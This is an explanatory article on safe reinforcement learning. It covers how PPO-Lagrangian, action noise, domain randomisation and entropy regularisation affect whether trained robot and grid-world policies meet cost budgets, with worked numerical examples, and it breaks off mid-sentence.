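# Action Randomisation and Environment Noise in Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Constraints

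## What is a safety constraint in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Researchers have used the method for board games, walking robots and drones, and they often train agents in a simulator, where a crash does no physical damage.

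No simulator matches the real world exactly, so engineers often add randomness to the agent's actions or to the simulated physics during training. They hope that a controller that has learned to handle these disturbances will also handle reality. In the real world, a robot that works near people must still do its job and must still avoid hitting anyone. The second requirement is a safety constraint. Whether noise helps the robot meet it depends on exactly what the constraint requires, and the word "safe" can mean quite different things in different papers.

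### States, actions and the policy gradient

The usual mathematical model of the task is the Markov decision process. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and the transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a drone, the state might be its position and speed, the action might be its thrust, and $P$ might describe the physics of flight, including gusts. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

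The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Here the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return $J(\pi)$, averaged over the random start, the policy's random choices and the environment's randomness.

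Policy-gradient methods do this by running the policy, checking which actions turned out better than usual, and making those actions more probable. "Better than usual" has an exact meaning, the advantage: the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the expected return from $s$ when the policy picks the action itself. In practice a second network estimates the value of each state, and the algorithm computes an estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$ for each step $t$. The weights then move in the direction

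$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right].$$

The gradient term points towards weights that make the action more probable. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. The transition probabilities $P$ do not appear in the formula and affect learning only through the samples, so an engineer can change what the policy learns by adding noise to the simulator, without changing the algorithm.

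When actions are continuous, such as a thrust between −1 and 1, the policy is usually a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The network outputs the mean, and a standard deviation sets the spread. If the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, about two thirds of the sampled thrusts fall between 0.2 and 0.6. This spread is the exploration noise, which lets the agent try thrusts other than the mean. It is part of the policy, so training can shrink it, and typically does. OpenAI's tutorial page *Proximal Policy Optimization* warns that a policy can lose its randomness while stuck in a mediocre solution. An entropy bonus can counter this by adding a term to the objective that grows with the policy's randomness, which rewards a wider spread in a Gaussian policy.

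### PPO and its clipped objective

Collecting samples is expensive, so it is tempting to take many gradient steps on the same batch. Doing that with the plain formula often leads to destructively large changes, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed. Their remedy, PPO, tracks the probability ratio

$$r_t = \frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}},$$

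where $p_t^{\text{new}}$ is the probability of the action taken at step $t$ under the new policy, and $p_t^{\text{old}}$ is its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO then maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t[\ell_t], \qquad \ell_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t & \text{if } \hat{A}_t \ge 0, \\ \max(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t & \text{if } \hat{A}_t < 0, \end{cases}$$

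typically with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Suppose an action had probability 0.10 and its advantage is +2. Raising the probability to 0.12 lifts the ratio to 1.2 and the term $\ell_t$ to 2.4. Beyond that the term stays at 2.4, and there is nothing to gain from going further. For an action with advantage −2, the gain stops once the probability has fallen to 0.08. The limit does not apply when an update has gone the wrong way. If that bad action has instead become 1.5 times as probable, the term is −3, the unclipped value, and the gradient still pulls the probability down.

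Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run on each task gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty. The full objective can also include a loss for the value network and the entropy bonus, but these experiments left the bonus out.

Clipping in PPO discourages any single update from moving the policy too far. It is not a safety constraint, because it doesn't take into account whether the drone hits a wall, and a policy can still learn dangerous behaviour over many small updates. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that clipping doesn't guarantee safety or even put a hard limit on the size of an update.

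### The constraint and its price

To state a safety requirement, researchers add a second signal, the cost, and a budget $d$ for it. In many benchmarks the cost is 1 for every step on which something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, whose standard problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return and $J_C$ the expected sum of costs over an episode. Achiam's experiments use $d = 25$ and episodes of 1,000 steps, so the agent may spend 2.5% of its time, on average, doing something unsafe.

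Achiam gives two reasons not to enforce safety by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. First, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a well-chosen penalty doesn't address violations during training.

PPO-Lagrangian handles the first problem by making the penalty weight adjustable. The weight $\lambda$, a Lagrange multiplier, acts as what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a "learned price of constraint violation". PPO runs as before, except that it replaces the ordinary advantage with a mixed one, $\hat{A}_r - \lambda \hat{A}_c$, where $\hat{A}_c$ is the advantage computed from costs. After each round the price moves. In the form that *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*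 (2026) uses,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\hat{J}_C - d)\right),$$

with $\hat{J}_C$ the measured average cost per episode and $\alpha$ a learning rate.

Take $\lambda = 0.5$, a budget of 25, a measured cost of 40, and $\alpha = 0.01$, the rate in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024). The new price is $0.5 + 0.01 \times (40 - 25) = 0.65$. Now consider a shortcut past an obstacle, with a reward advantage of 1.2 and a cost advantage of 2. At the old price its mixed advantage was $1.2 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0.2$, so PPO made the shortcut more common. At the new price it is $1.2 - 0.65 \times 2 = -0.1$, and PPO makes it rarer. If the average cost then drops to 15, the price falls to 0.55, the mixed advantage returns to +0.1, and the shortcut comes back. (Some implementations, including the one in *Vision--Language Signals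 in Constrained RL* (2026), pass the gap between cost and budget through the Adam optimiser, which changes the size of the step.)

That relapse is a known weakness of the method. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for cost, is in effect a running total of past overruns, so it keeps rising while the cost is above its limit, even if the cost is already falling. By the time it stops rising, it is often too high. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) identified this as what control engineers call integral control, and showed a run in which the cost and the multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart. Their PID method also adjusts the multiplier according to the current overrun and its trend. The *Case Study* for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, shows the same pattern on four tasks.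 Costs swing widely under PPO-Lagrangian, with large extremes, and the PID version markedly reduces these swings.

PPO-Lagrangian lowers the average cost by the end of training, but also lowers the reward. Across the 18 constrained tasks of Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments, Achiam found that the final policies' cost overrun was 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's, and their return was 24% of PPO's. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, the normalised return was 0.0, and a policy that makes no progress on its task can easily stay within a cost budget.

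### Three meanings of "safe"

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to write a safety constraint. For experiments with noise, three meanings are worth keeping apart:

- Safe on average: the expected cost is within budget, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t] \le d$.
- Safe in most episodes: only a small share $\delta$ of episodes goes over budget, $\mathbb{P}(\sum_t c_t > d) \le \delta$.
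- Never unsafe: the probability of entering an unsafe state, at any step of any episode, is zero.

PPO-Lagrangian aims for safety on average, and evaluations often check only the average too. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) calls a policy safe when its mean cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. A policy with a cost of 26 in 96% of episodes and 0 in the rest would pass with a mean of 24.96, despite exceeding the limit in nearly every episode. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint, which is also on expected cost, does not bound the cost of every individual run.

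*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example showing that such a policy can also be optimal for the problem as written. The agent has two actions. "Left" brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and the agent may choose again; "right" ends the episode. With an average damage budget of 5, the best policy that depends only on the current state goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its expected damage is exactly 5, but the chance of six or more units is $(5/6)^6$, or about 33%. About one episode in twenty brings 16 units or more, over three times the budget.

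| Policy | Mean return | Mean damage | Episodes over 5 | Episodes with any damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left with probability 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 33% | 83% |
| Left five times, then right | 5 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The policy that goes left exactly five times earns the same return and never exceeds the budget. However, it must count its left moves, and an ordinary policy depends only on the current state. Castellano and colleagues prove that, in this example, the only ordinary policy certain to stay within the budget always goes right and earns nothing. Adding the remaining budget to the state solves this problem, and PPOSauté, one of the PPO variants in *CRAX*, does something similar.

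A tight enough budget on average cost can partly stand in for the stricter meanings of a safety constraint. Wachi and colleagues bound the probability of ever entering an unsafe state by the expected number of unsafe steps. An average budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore keeps the chance of any unsafe step at or below 1%. With the usual budget of 25, the bound is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1. A low probability of entering an unsafe state also doesn't guarantee a low average cost. A policy that is safe in 99% of episodes and unsafe on all 1,000 steps of the rest has a mean cost of 10, so it would fail a budget of 5. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that average and probabilistic constraints are not equivalent, and they extend a constrained training method to handle probabilistic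 constraints directly.

### When and where the constraint has to hold

A constraint can apply during training, after deployment, or both. In a simulator, violations during training harm nobody, so only the finished policy matters. When a robot learns on real hardware, every crash during training is real. PPO-Lagrangian is poorly suited to that case because it raises the penalty only after the costs have occurred, and Achiam notes that with this kind of update only the policy at convergence comes with a guarantee. A more fundamental problem is that algorithms like PPO discard old data after each round, so they have to keep experiencing unsafe events to keep learning about them. Achiam therefore recommends reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps over all of training, alongside the final policy's cost. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps,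 a rate above 0.025 means that the average training episode was over budget, however well the final policy does.

Some newer methods offer guarantees during training. Mestres and colleagues prove that, if the initial policy is safe, their method keeps the constraint violation within a bound throughout training with high probability. The bound depends on the bias of the estimates and shrinks as each update uses more episodes. They ran a version with PPO-style estimates on a humanoid robot and a small drone, without further training on the hardware, but they say this version did not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

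The distinction between robustness of return and robustness of safety also matters after deployment. Robustness of return means that the reward stays high when conditions differ from the nominal environment, which has no added perturbation. Robustness of safety means that the cost stays within the constraint under the same change. A policy can have either one without the other. Suppose a delivery robot has a cost budget of 25, and the floor becomes slippery. One policy still takes corners at full speed, so its cost rises from 20 to 60, while its return drops only from 100 to 97. Another policy stops at the first skid, so its return falls to 10 and its cost to zero. An experiment that measures only reward would favour the first policy and miss its collisions.

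The expected cost $J_C$ is an average over the episodes that a policy produces in a given environment, so a policy with a measured cost of 20 in one environment must be measured again in another. A policy trained in one environment may fail in a slightly different one because the changed physics leads it into states that it rarely or never encountered in training, where its mistakes have not been corrected.

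## Where can randomness be added, and what does each kind change?

Adding noise during training is an easy way to expose a policy to unfamiliar states. Noise can enter when the policy chooses an action, when the motors carry it out, or when the physics determines the next state. Training can reduce noise in the policy's choice, but the learning algorithm treats any later noise as part of the environment.

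In the table, $a_t$ is the action the policy chooses and $\tilde a_t$ is the action the environment executes, where the two differ. Each $z_t$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, and $b_t$ is a random action from a fixed distribution $u$, such as the uniform one.

| Kind of noise | Formula | How long one draw lasts | Can training shrink it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the policy | $a_t = \mu_\theta(s_t) + \sigma z_t$ | One step | Yes |
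| Time-correlated exploration noise | $a_t = \mu_\theta(s_t) + \sigma n_t$, where $n_t = \beta n_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,z_t$ | Fades over several steps | Yes, if training adjusts $\sigma$ |
| Random replacement | $\tilde a_t = a_t$ with probability $1-p$, otherwise $b_t$ | One step | No |
| Mixing | $\tilde a_t = (1-\alpha)\,a_t + \alpha\, b_t$ | One step | No |
| Random force | $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t)$, where $w_t$ is the force | One step | No |
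| Domain randomisation | $s_{t+1} \sim P_\xi(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $\xi$ holds the physical parameters | One episode | No |

The first two rows are exploration noise. PPO normally uses the first, but its independent draws tend to cancel, so a drone pushed left and then right hardly moves. Time-correlated noise carries part of each push into the next. With $\beta = 0.9$, the spread at any single step is the same as with independent noise, but the push accumulated over many steps is typically about 4.4 times as large. The drone therefore drifts into states it would otherwise rarely visit.

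### Noise from outside the policy

Random replacement and mixing are both forms of action randomisation. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) compares replacement to an abrupt event, such as a sudden push, and mixing to a constant interfering force. Suppose a drone's policy chooses a thrust of 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. With a replacement probability of 0.1, the drone usually gets exactly 0.4, but one time in ten it gets a random thrust, which could be full reverse. Mixing with $\alpha = 0.1$ always gives it a thrust between 0.26 and 0.46. Mixing also weakens the controls, because a command of full thrust delivers only 0.9 on average.

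Dynamics noise disturbs the system's motion without changing the action. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) used a cart that must balance a pole. The action disturbance added a force to the cart, where the motor also acts, while the dynamics disturbance tapped the top of the pole, which the motor can't push directly. The study also disturbed the sensor readings, which changes what the policy observes but not the physics. Some test environments change the state directly instead of applying a force. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019), a set of small artificial environments, adds Gaussian noise to the state in its continuous version and sometimes sends the agent to a random wrong state in its discrete version. This is easy to program, but it can produce jumps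 that no physical force would cause.

Domain randomisation differs from dynamics noise in how long each draw lasts. Suppose that a floor is slippery half the time, that every step on a slippery floor adds 1 to the cost, and that an episode has 50 steps and a budget of 30. With dynamics noise, the simulator redraws the floor at each step, so the mean cost is 25 and about 6% of episodes go over budget. With domain randomisation, it draws the floor once per episode, so the mean cost is still 25, but half of all episodes cost 50. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its penalty according to the average cost, so it would respond to both cases in the same way. A policy with memory could notice the first few skids and slow down if the floor stayed the same for the whole episode, but this would be pointless if the floor were redrawn at each step, because earlier skids would not help predict the next one.

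Adversarial perturbation is the non-random counterpart of these disturbances. In the versions that Tessler and colleagues study, a second policy chooses $b_t$ to minimise the agent's return, and $p$ or $\alpha$ limits its influence. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) uses the same replacement model, with an upper limit on the probability that the adversary takes control. An adversary can be much more harmful than random noise. If a robot can move in four directions, ten uniformly random moves all go towards a particular wall about once in a million tries, whereas an adversary in control for ten steps can choose that direction every time.

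### Why action randomisation is a change in the dynamics

Let $K(\tilde a|a)$ be the probability that the environment executes $\tilde a$ when the policy has chosen $a$. The choice influences the next state only through the executed action, so the probability of reaching $s'$ is an average over everything that might be executed:

$$\tilde P(s'|s,a) = \sum_{\tilde a} K(\tilde a|a)\,P(s'|s,\tilde a).$$

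The policy does not appear on the right-hand side. $\tilde P$ is therefore an ordinary transition function, and training with action randomisation in the original environment is the same problem as training without it in an environment that follows $\tilde P$. For random replacement, the sum becomes

$$\tilde P(s'|s,a) = (1-p)\,P(s'|s,a) + p\sum_b u(b)\,P(s'|s,b).$$

A robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west, but with probability 0.2 the simulator replaces its intended move with a uniformly random one. A quarter of the random moves match the intended one, so a robot that intends to go north does so with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.85$ and goes in each of the other directions with probability 0.05. Someone who saw only the commands and the resulting positions couldn't tell whether the robot had a faulty controller or an icy floor.

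Rewards and costs must be averaged in the same way if they depend on the executed action, and Tessler and colleagues include the changed rewards in their version of the equivalence. A policy that meets a cost budget during noisy training therefore meets it for the noisy environment, but may not meet it for the nominal one.

*Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses the equivalence to train a policy meant to cope with a range of possible physics, using only one simulator. During training, an opponent policy chooses the actions part of the time, which has the same effect as changing the simulator.

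Action randomisation cannot imitate every physical effect, because it only blends outcomes that the robot's own actions could have produced. If a drone controls only its vertical thrust, random thrust will not give it practice with a sideways gust. Added mass is also hard to imitate. Tessler and colleagues liken a heavier robot to one with an adversary pushing against it, but noise that averages zero does not push steadily. The formula also requires the noise to be independent from one step to the next. If a random push persists, the next state depends on the push as well as on $s$ and $a$, and the equivalence holds only if the push is added to the state.

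### What PPO's gradient sees

Since $\tilde P$ is an ordinary transition function, PPO can train in it unmodified. The policy gradient is valid in any environment, as long as the action in its formula is one the policy drew. The training program therefore has to store the intended action and its probability, and treat the substitution as part of the environment.

If the policy selects north in one sample but the simulator moves the robot east into a wall, PPO makes north less probable, even though north did not cause the collision. A random replacement is equally likely whichever action the policy selects, so these errors cancel over many samples. Replacement still slows learning because it adds variance and makes the actions harder to tell apart. With a 0.2 chance of replacement, the difference in expected outcome between two actions shrinks to 80% of its original size, if later behaviour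 stays the same.

It is a mistake to store the executed action and update the policy as though it had drawn that action. Suppose the policy chooses north with probability 0.7 and each other direction with probability 0.1. After the random replacements, north makes up $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.05 = 61\%$ of the executed moves, and each other direction makes up 13%. Suppose also that all four directions are equally good, but the value network rates the current state too low by 1, so every estimated advantage is 1 instead of 0. In a softmax policy, which turns a score for each action into a probability, the average gradient for each score is then the action's frequency in the data minus its probability under the policy.

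If PPO records the intended actions, each action's frequency minus its probability under the policy is $0.70 - 0.70 = 0$ for north and $0.10 - 0.10 = 0$ for each other direction, so the value network's error does no harm on average. If PPO records the executed actions, the difference is $0.61 - 0.70 = -0.09$ for north and $0.13 - 0.10 = +0.03$ for each other direction. PPO then makes the policy too random if the value network rates the state too low, and too certain if it rates the state too high. In PPO-Lagrangian, the same bias affects the cost advantages and distorts the policy's response to danger.

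Executed actions can be used if the formula uses the probability with which they actually occur, which in this example is $0.8\,\pi_\theta(\tilde a|s) + 0.05$. Adding the noise inside the simulator is simpler, because PPO then never receives the executed action. With time-correlated exploration noise, the action's distribution depends on the previous noise value $n_{t-1}$. It is a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta(s_t) + \sigma\beta n_{t-1}$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$, so computing the action's probability density with mean $\mu_\theta(s_t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is wrong.

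Some methods deliberately change how an action's probability is computed. In *Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman and Xue, 2022), the agent samples the executed action from the usual Gaussian, and the algorithm randomly shifts the mean only when PPO computes that action's probability. The environment gets no extra noise.

PPO can shrink the policy's own randomness, as Rahman and Xue observed, but not external noise. Suppose a policy with a standard deviation of 0.2 controls a motor that adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. The executed thrust then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.15^2} = 0.25$. If training shrinks the policy's own spread to 0.02, the total falls to about 0.15, which is nearly the minimum the motor noise allows. On the grid, even a policy that always chooses north will go north only 85% of the time. Entropy regularisation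 can keep the policy's own spread from shrinking, but an engineer can still switch that spread off. The policy can only deal with external noise by choosing actions that have tolerable results even when the noise disrupts them.

### Training a random policy and deploying its mode

After training, engineers commonly switch off the exploration noise and always take the mode of the policy's action distribution, which for a Gaussian policy is the mean $\mu_\theta(s)$. This deterministic policy can have a different return and cost from the random policy, whose return PPO maximised and whose cost PPO-Lagrangian measured during training.

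In the two-action example from Castellano and colleagues, the random policy takes the damaging left move with probability 5/6 and meets its average budget exactly. Always taking its most likely action instead means always going left, so the episode never ends and the damage grows without limit.

An ordinary Markov decision process without constraints always has an optimal deterministic policy. A limit on average cost can change that, because a random policy can mix a high-cost action with a safe one so that the average cost exactly meets the limit. Tessler and colleagues prove that the best policy may also have to be random when an adversary mixes its own action into the agent's.

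Switching off exploration noise can also make a policy safer. If a drone's average path runs 10 cm from a wall, the noise may be the only reason it ever hits the wall.

Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, worked out how large the gap in return can be. They treat the random policy as a deterministic policy $\mu_\theta$ plus noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $m$ action dimensions. They assume that shifting the action at step $t$ by a distance $x$ changes the expected return by at most $L_t x$. The noise shifts the action by at most $\sigma\sqrt m$ on average. Adding up the steps, with $L = \sum_t L_t$, gives

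$$|J(\mu_\theta) - J(\pi_\theta)| \le L\,\sigma\sqrt m.$$

Applying this bound twice shows that the deterministic version of the best random policy falls short of the best deterministic policy by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt m$. Montenegro and colleagues also construct a case in which the shortfall is at least $0.28L\sigma\sqrt m$, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

For practical values of $\sigma$, though, the bound may be too loose to be useful. $L$ can be of the order of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no two returns can differ by more than 200, so with $L = 10{,}000$ and one action dimension the bound is informative only for $\sigma$ below 0.02. The assumption behind the bound also fails for some hazards that matter for safety, such as a wall in a deterministic simulator that the agent clears with a thrust of 0.60 but hits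 with 0.61.

Gradient estimates become less reliable as the noise level $\sigma$ shrinks. In theory, with fixed noise, the number of samples needed grows as $1/\delta^3$, where $\delta$ is the permitted error in reaching the best random policy. If $\sigma$ shrinks along with $\delta$, so that the deployed policy comes close to the best deterministic one, the exponent rises to 5 or 7, depending on how smooth the environment is. Halving the error then takes 32 or 128 times as many samples, instead of 8.

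Montenegro and colleagues found the same trade-off on three simulated robots. They trained linear policies with GPOMDP, a policy-gradient algorithm without PPO's clipping, at five noise variances from 0.01 to 100. The gap between the random policy and its deterministic version widened as the variance grew. Some extra noise still improved the deployed policies, and the best ones came from a variance of 1 on one robot and 10 on the other two.

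### Switching off the noise under a constraint

Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) extend this theory to cost budgets in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The preliminary version, *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), did not analyse what happens when the noise is switched off. Their algorithm, C-PG, works much like PPO-Lagrangian without the clipping. Its multiplier update also subtracts a small term $\omega\lambda$, which pulls the penalty towards zero and helps the method converge.

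Switching off the noise can change the expected cost by at most $L_C\,\sigma\sqrt m$, where $L_C$ measures how sensitive the cost is to the actions. For the combined objective of return and weighted cost, the change is at most $(1+\lambda)L\sigma\sqrt m$, where $L$ is the larger of the return's and the cost's sensitivities. The guarantee is therefore weakest when $\lambda$ is large, which tends to happen when the constraint is hard to satisfy. In the full convergence result, a small final error requires a small $\omega$, which allows a large $\lambda$, so the bound requires $\sigma$ to shrink roughly with the square of the error.

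Training with a stricter budget offers some protection. Montenegro and colleagues point out that it can offset the algorithm's remaining error and bring the expected violation to zero. By the bound on the cost, it can also offset any increase in expected cost from switching off the noise. For example, if $L_C\,\sigma\sqrt m$ is 3 and the real budget is 25, a random policy that meets a budget of 22 will have an expected cost of at most 25 once its noise is switched off. Individual episodes can still exceed the budget, because this limits only the average cost, and in a realistic simulator nobody knows $L_C$.

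None of these guarantees covers PPO. The proofs assume unclipped gradients, a fixed $\sigma$, and an objective in which training can't get stuck at a solution much worse than the best one. PPO implementations usually learn $\sigma$, and Montenegro and colleagues note that the known guarantees then fail even for simpler policy-gradient methods. The cost logged during PPO-Lagrangian training is that of the random policy, so the cost of its mode can only be measured by running the mode.

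## Why would action noise teach a policy to keep away from danger?

If an agent sometimes moves at random, walking along the edge of a cliff is risky even when its planned route is perfect. The standard example comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). An agent has to cross a grid from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs beside the cliff.

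Sutton and Barto compared the algorithms SARSA and Q-learning on this task. Both learn a value for each action in each state, and both explored by moving at random 10% of the time. Q-learning values the next state as if the agent will take the best action there, while SARSA uses the action the agent takes next, which is sometimes random. The Q-learning agent learned the edge route and sometimes fell off during training. The SARSA agent learned a longer route further from the cliff and earned more reward while training.

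SARSA is called on-policy because it learns the value of the policy it is running, including its random moves. PPO is also on-policy. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the value of a policy without random moves while running one that has them.

### When does the detour pay?

Suppose the short route has ten steps beside the cliff, and the agent makes a uniformly random move with probability $\varepsilon$. A quarter of the random moves go over the edge, so each step has a chance $\varepsilon/4$ of a fall and the ten steps bring about $2.5\varepsilon$ falls. At 100 per fall, the expected loss is $250\varepsilon$. Walking one row further from the edge adds two steps, one out and one back. Falling from that row takes two bad moves, which is rare enough to ignore in a first estimate. The detour is therefore better when

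$$250\,\varepsilon > 2,$$

which means above $\varepsilon = 0.8\%$. At Sutton and Barto's 10%, the edge costs about 25 in expected falls and the detour costs little more than 2.

Action noise teaches the policy to keep away from the edge only because a fall carries a larger penalty than an ordinary step. If a fall ended the episode with the same penalty of 1 as any other step, the best policy would be to jump off immediately to avoid further penalties, and adding noise would not change that.

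The threshold changes if falls are limited by a budget instead of penalised. Suppose a fall does not affect the reward but adds 1 to a separate cost, and the budget allows an average of 0.1 falls per episode. The edge route stays within this budget until $\varepsilon$ reaches 4%.

| Random moves in training | Falls per episode on the edge route | Best policy within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Edge |
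| 2% | 0.05 | Edge |
| 10% | 0.25 | Edge in 40% of episodes, detour in 60% |

In the last row, PPO-Lagrangian would raise the penalty for a fall to about 8, where the expected penalty on the edge route, $0.25 \times 8$, equals the detour's two extra steps. A policy trained with 2% noise has no reason to leave the edge, so under a budget, weak training noise can leave the policy unchanged. If the real robot then makes random moves 10% of the time, it will fall 0.25 times per episode, two and a half times the budget, just as it would with a policy trained without noise.

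The effect also depends on whether training can remove the noise. Sutton and Barto point out that if $\varepsilon$ gradually shrinks to zero, SARSA also converges to the edge route. PPO can likewise make its own policy less random, after which the edge is no longer risky in training. Training cannot reduce action randomisation, so even Q-learning would learn the detour under it.

### Entropy and the number of safe actions

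Entropy regularisation is a middle case. The randomness belongs to the policy, but the policy loses reward if it gives that randomness up. The best-known algorithm of this kind is SAC, which *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced. SAC is off-policy, and it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + \tau\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\right], \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\ln \pi(a|s),$$

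where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy in one state and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much entropy is worth. (For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.) A policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0, and one that spreads its choices evenly over $n$ actions has entropy $\ln n$.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of this objective near a safety constraint. The constraint is that the system must never enter a given set of failure states. A state is viable if some policy can avoid failure forever from there. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall ten metres away has not crashed yet, but its state is unviable because the driver can no longer prevent the crash. A viable action is one that keeps the system in a viable state.

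A perfectly safe policy gives unviable actions zero probability. It can therefore only spread its choices over the viable ones, which limits its entropy:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) \le \ln(\text{number of viable actions in } s).$$

In the middle of the grid all four moves are viable, so the policy's entropy can be at most $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Next to the cliff only three are viable, so the limit is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The policy therefore loses up to 0.29 in entropy on every step beside the cliff, even if it never falls.

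Suppose an agent with an entropy bonus and a hard safety constraint can choose between two paths of ten steps each. At each step, three of the four actions are safe on the edge path and all four are safe on the inner path, and all safe actions make equal progress. The inner path earns 2 less in reward, but without discounting its entropy is higher by $10\,(\ln 4 - \ln 3) \approx 2.88$. If entropy has weight $\tau$, the agent should take the inner path when $2.88\,\tau > 2$, or $\tau > 0.69$. The size of the penalty for a fall does not affect this choice. The agent avoids the edge because it has fewer safe actions there, whereas an agent whose moves are randomised avoids it because it might fall.

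The effect also spreads outwards. To avoid the cells beside the cliff, the policy has to make moves towards them less likely. This lowers its entropy in the next row of cells, so it tends to avoid those too, and so on. The effect weakens with distance because the policy would lose too much entropy if it ruled out every move that might eventually lead to the cliff.

Massiani and colleagues measure robustness by the policy's total discounted entropy, $S(\pi)$. Counting the viable actions in each state would be simpler but can be misleading. Most of a state's many viable actions may lead to states with few viable actions, yet a policy could pass through it and still score well as long as one action led to states with many. $S(\pi)$ counts an action only if the policy might take it, and it also accounts for the options that follow.

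They prove that this measure never falls as the temperature rises, and the argument is short. Let $\pi_1$ be optimal for temperature $\tau_1$ and $\pi_2$ for a higher temperature $\tau_2$, and write $G$ for the expected return. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own temperature:

$$G(\pi_1) + \tau_1 S(\pi_1) \ge G(\pi_2) + \tau_1 S(\pi_2), \qquad G(\pi_2) + \tau_2 S(\pi_2) \ge G(\pi_1) + \tau_2 S(\pi_1).$$

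Adding the two inequalities gives $(\tau_2 - \tau_1)\,(S(\pi_2) - S(\pi_1)) \ge 0$, so the policy with the higher temperature has at least as much total entropy. Massiani and colleagues give experimental evidence that such a policy also survives more action noise, but they leave a formal proof to future work.

### How a penalty stands in for the constraint

An algorithm like SAC starts without information about which actions are viable, so it can't exclude the others. It can only learn from failures, each of which incurs a penalty $p$. In earlier work without entropy, Massiani and other co-authors showed that a large enough finite penalty gives exactly the same solutions as the hard constraint.

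With entropy the match can only be approximate, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. That probability is proportional to $e^{q/\tau}$, where $q$ is the action's value including future entropy. Consider an agent beside the cliff with three equally good safe moves and one move that is worse by $p$. It steps off the cliff with probability

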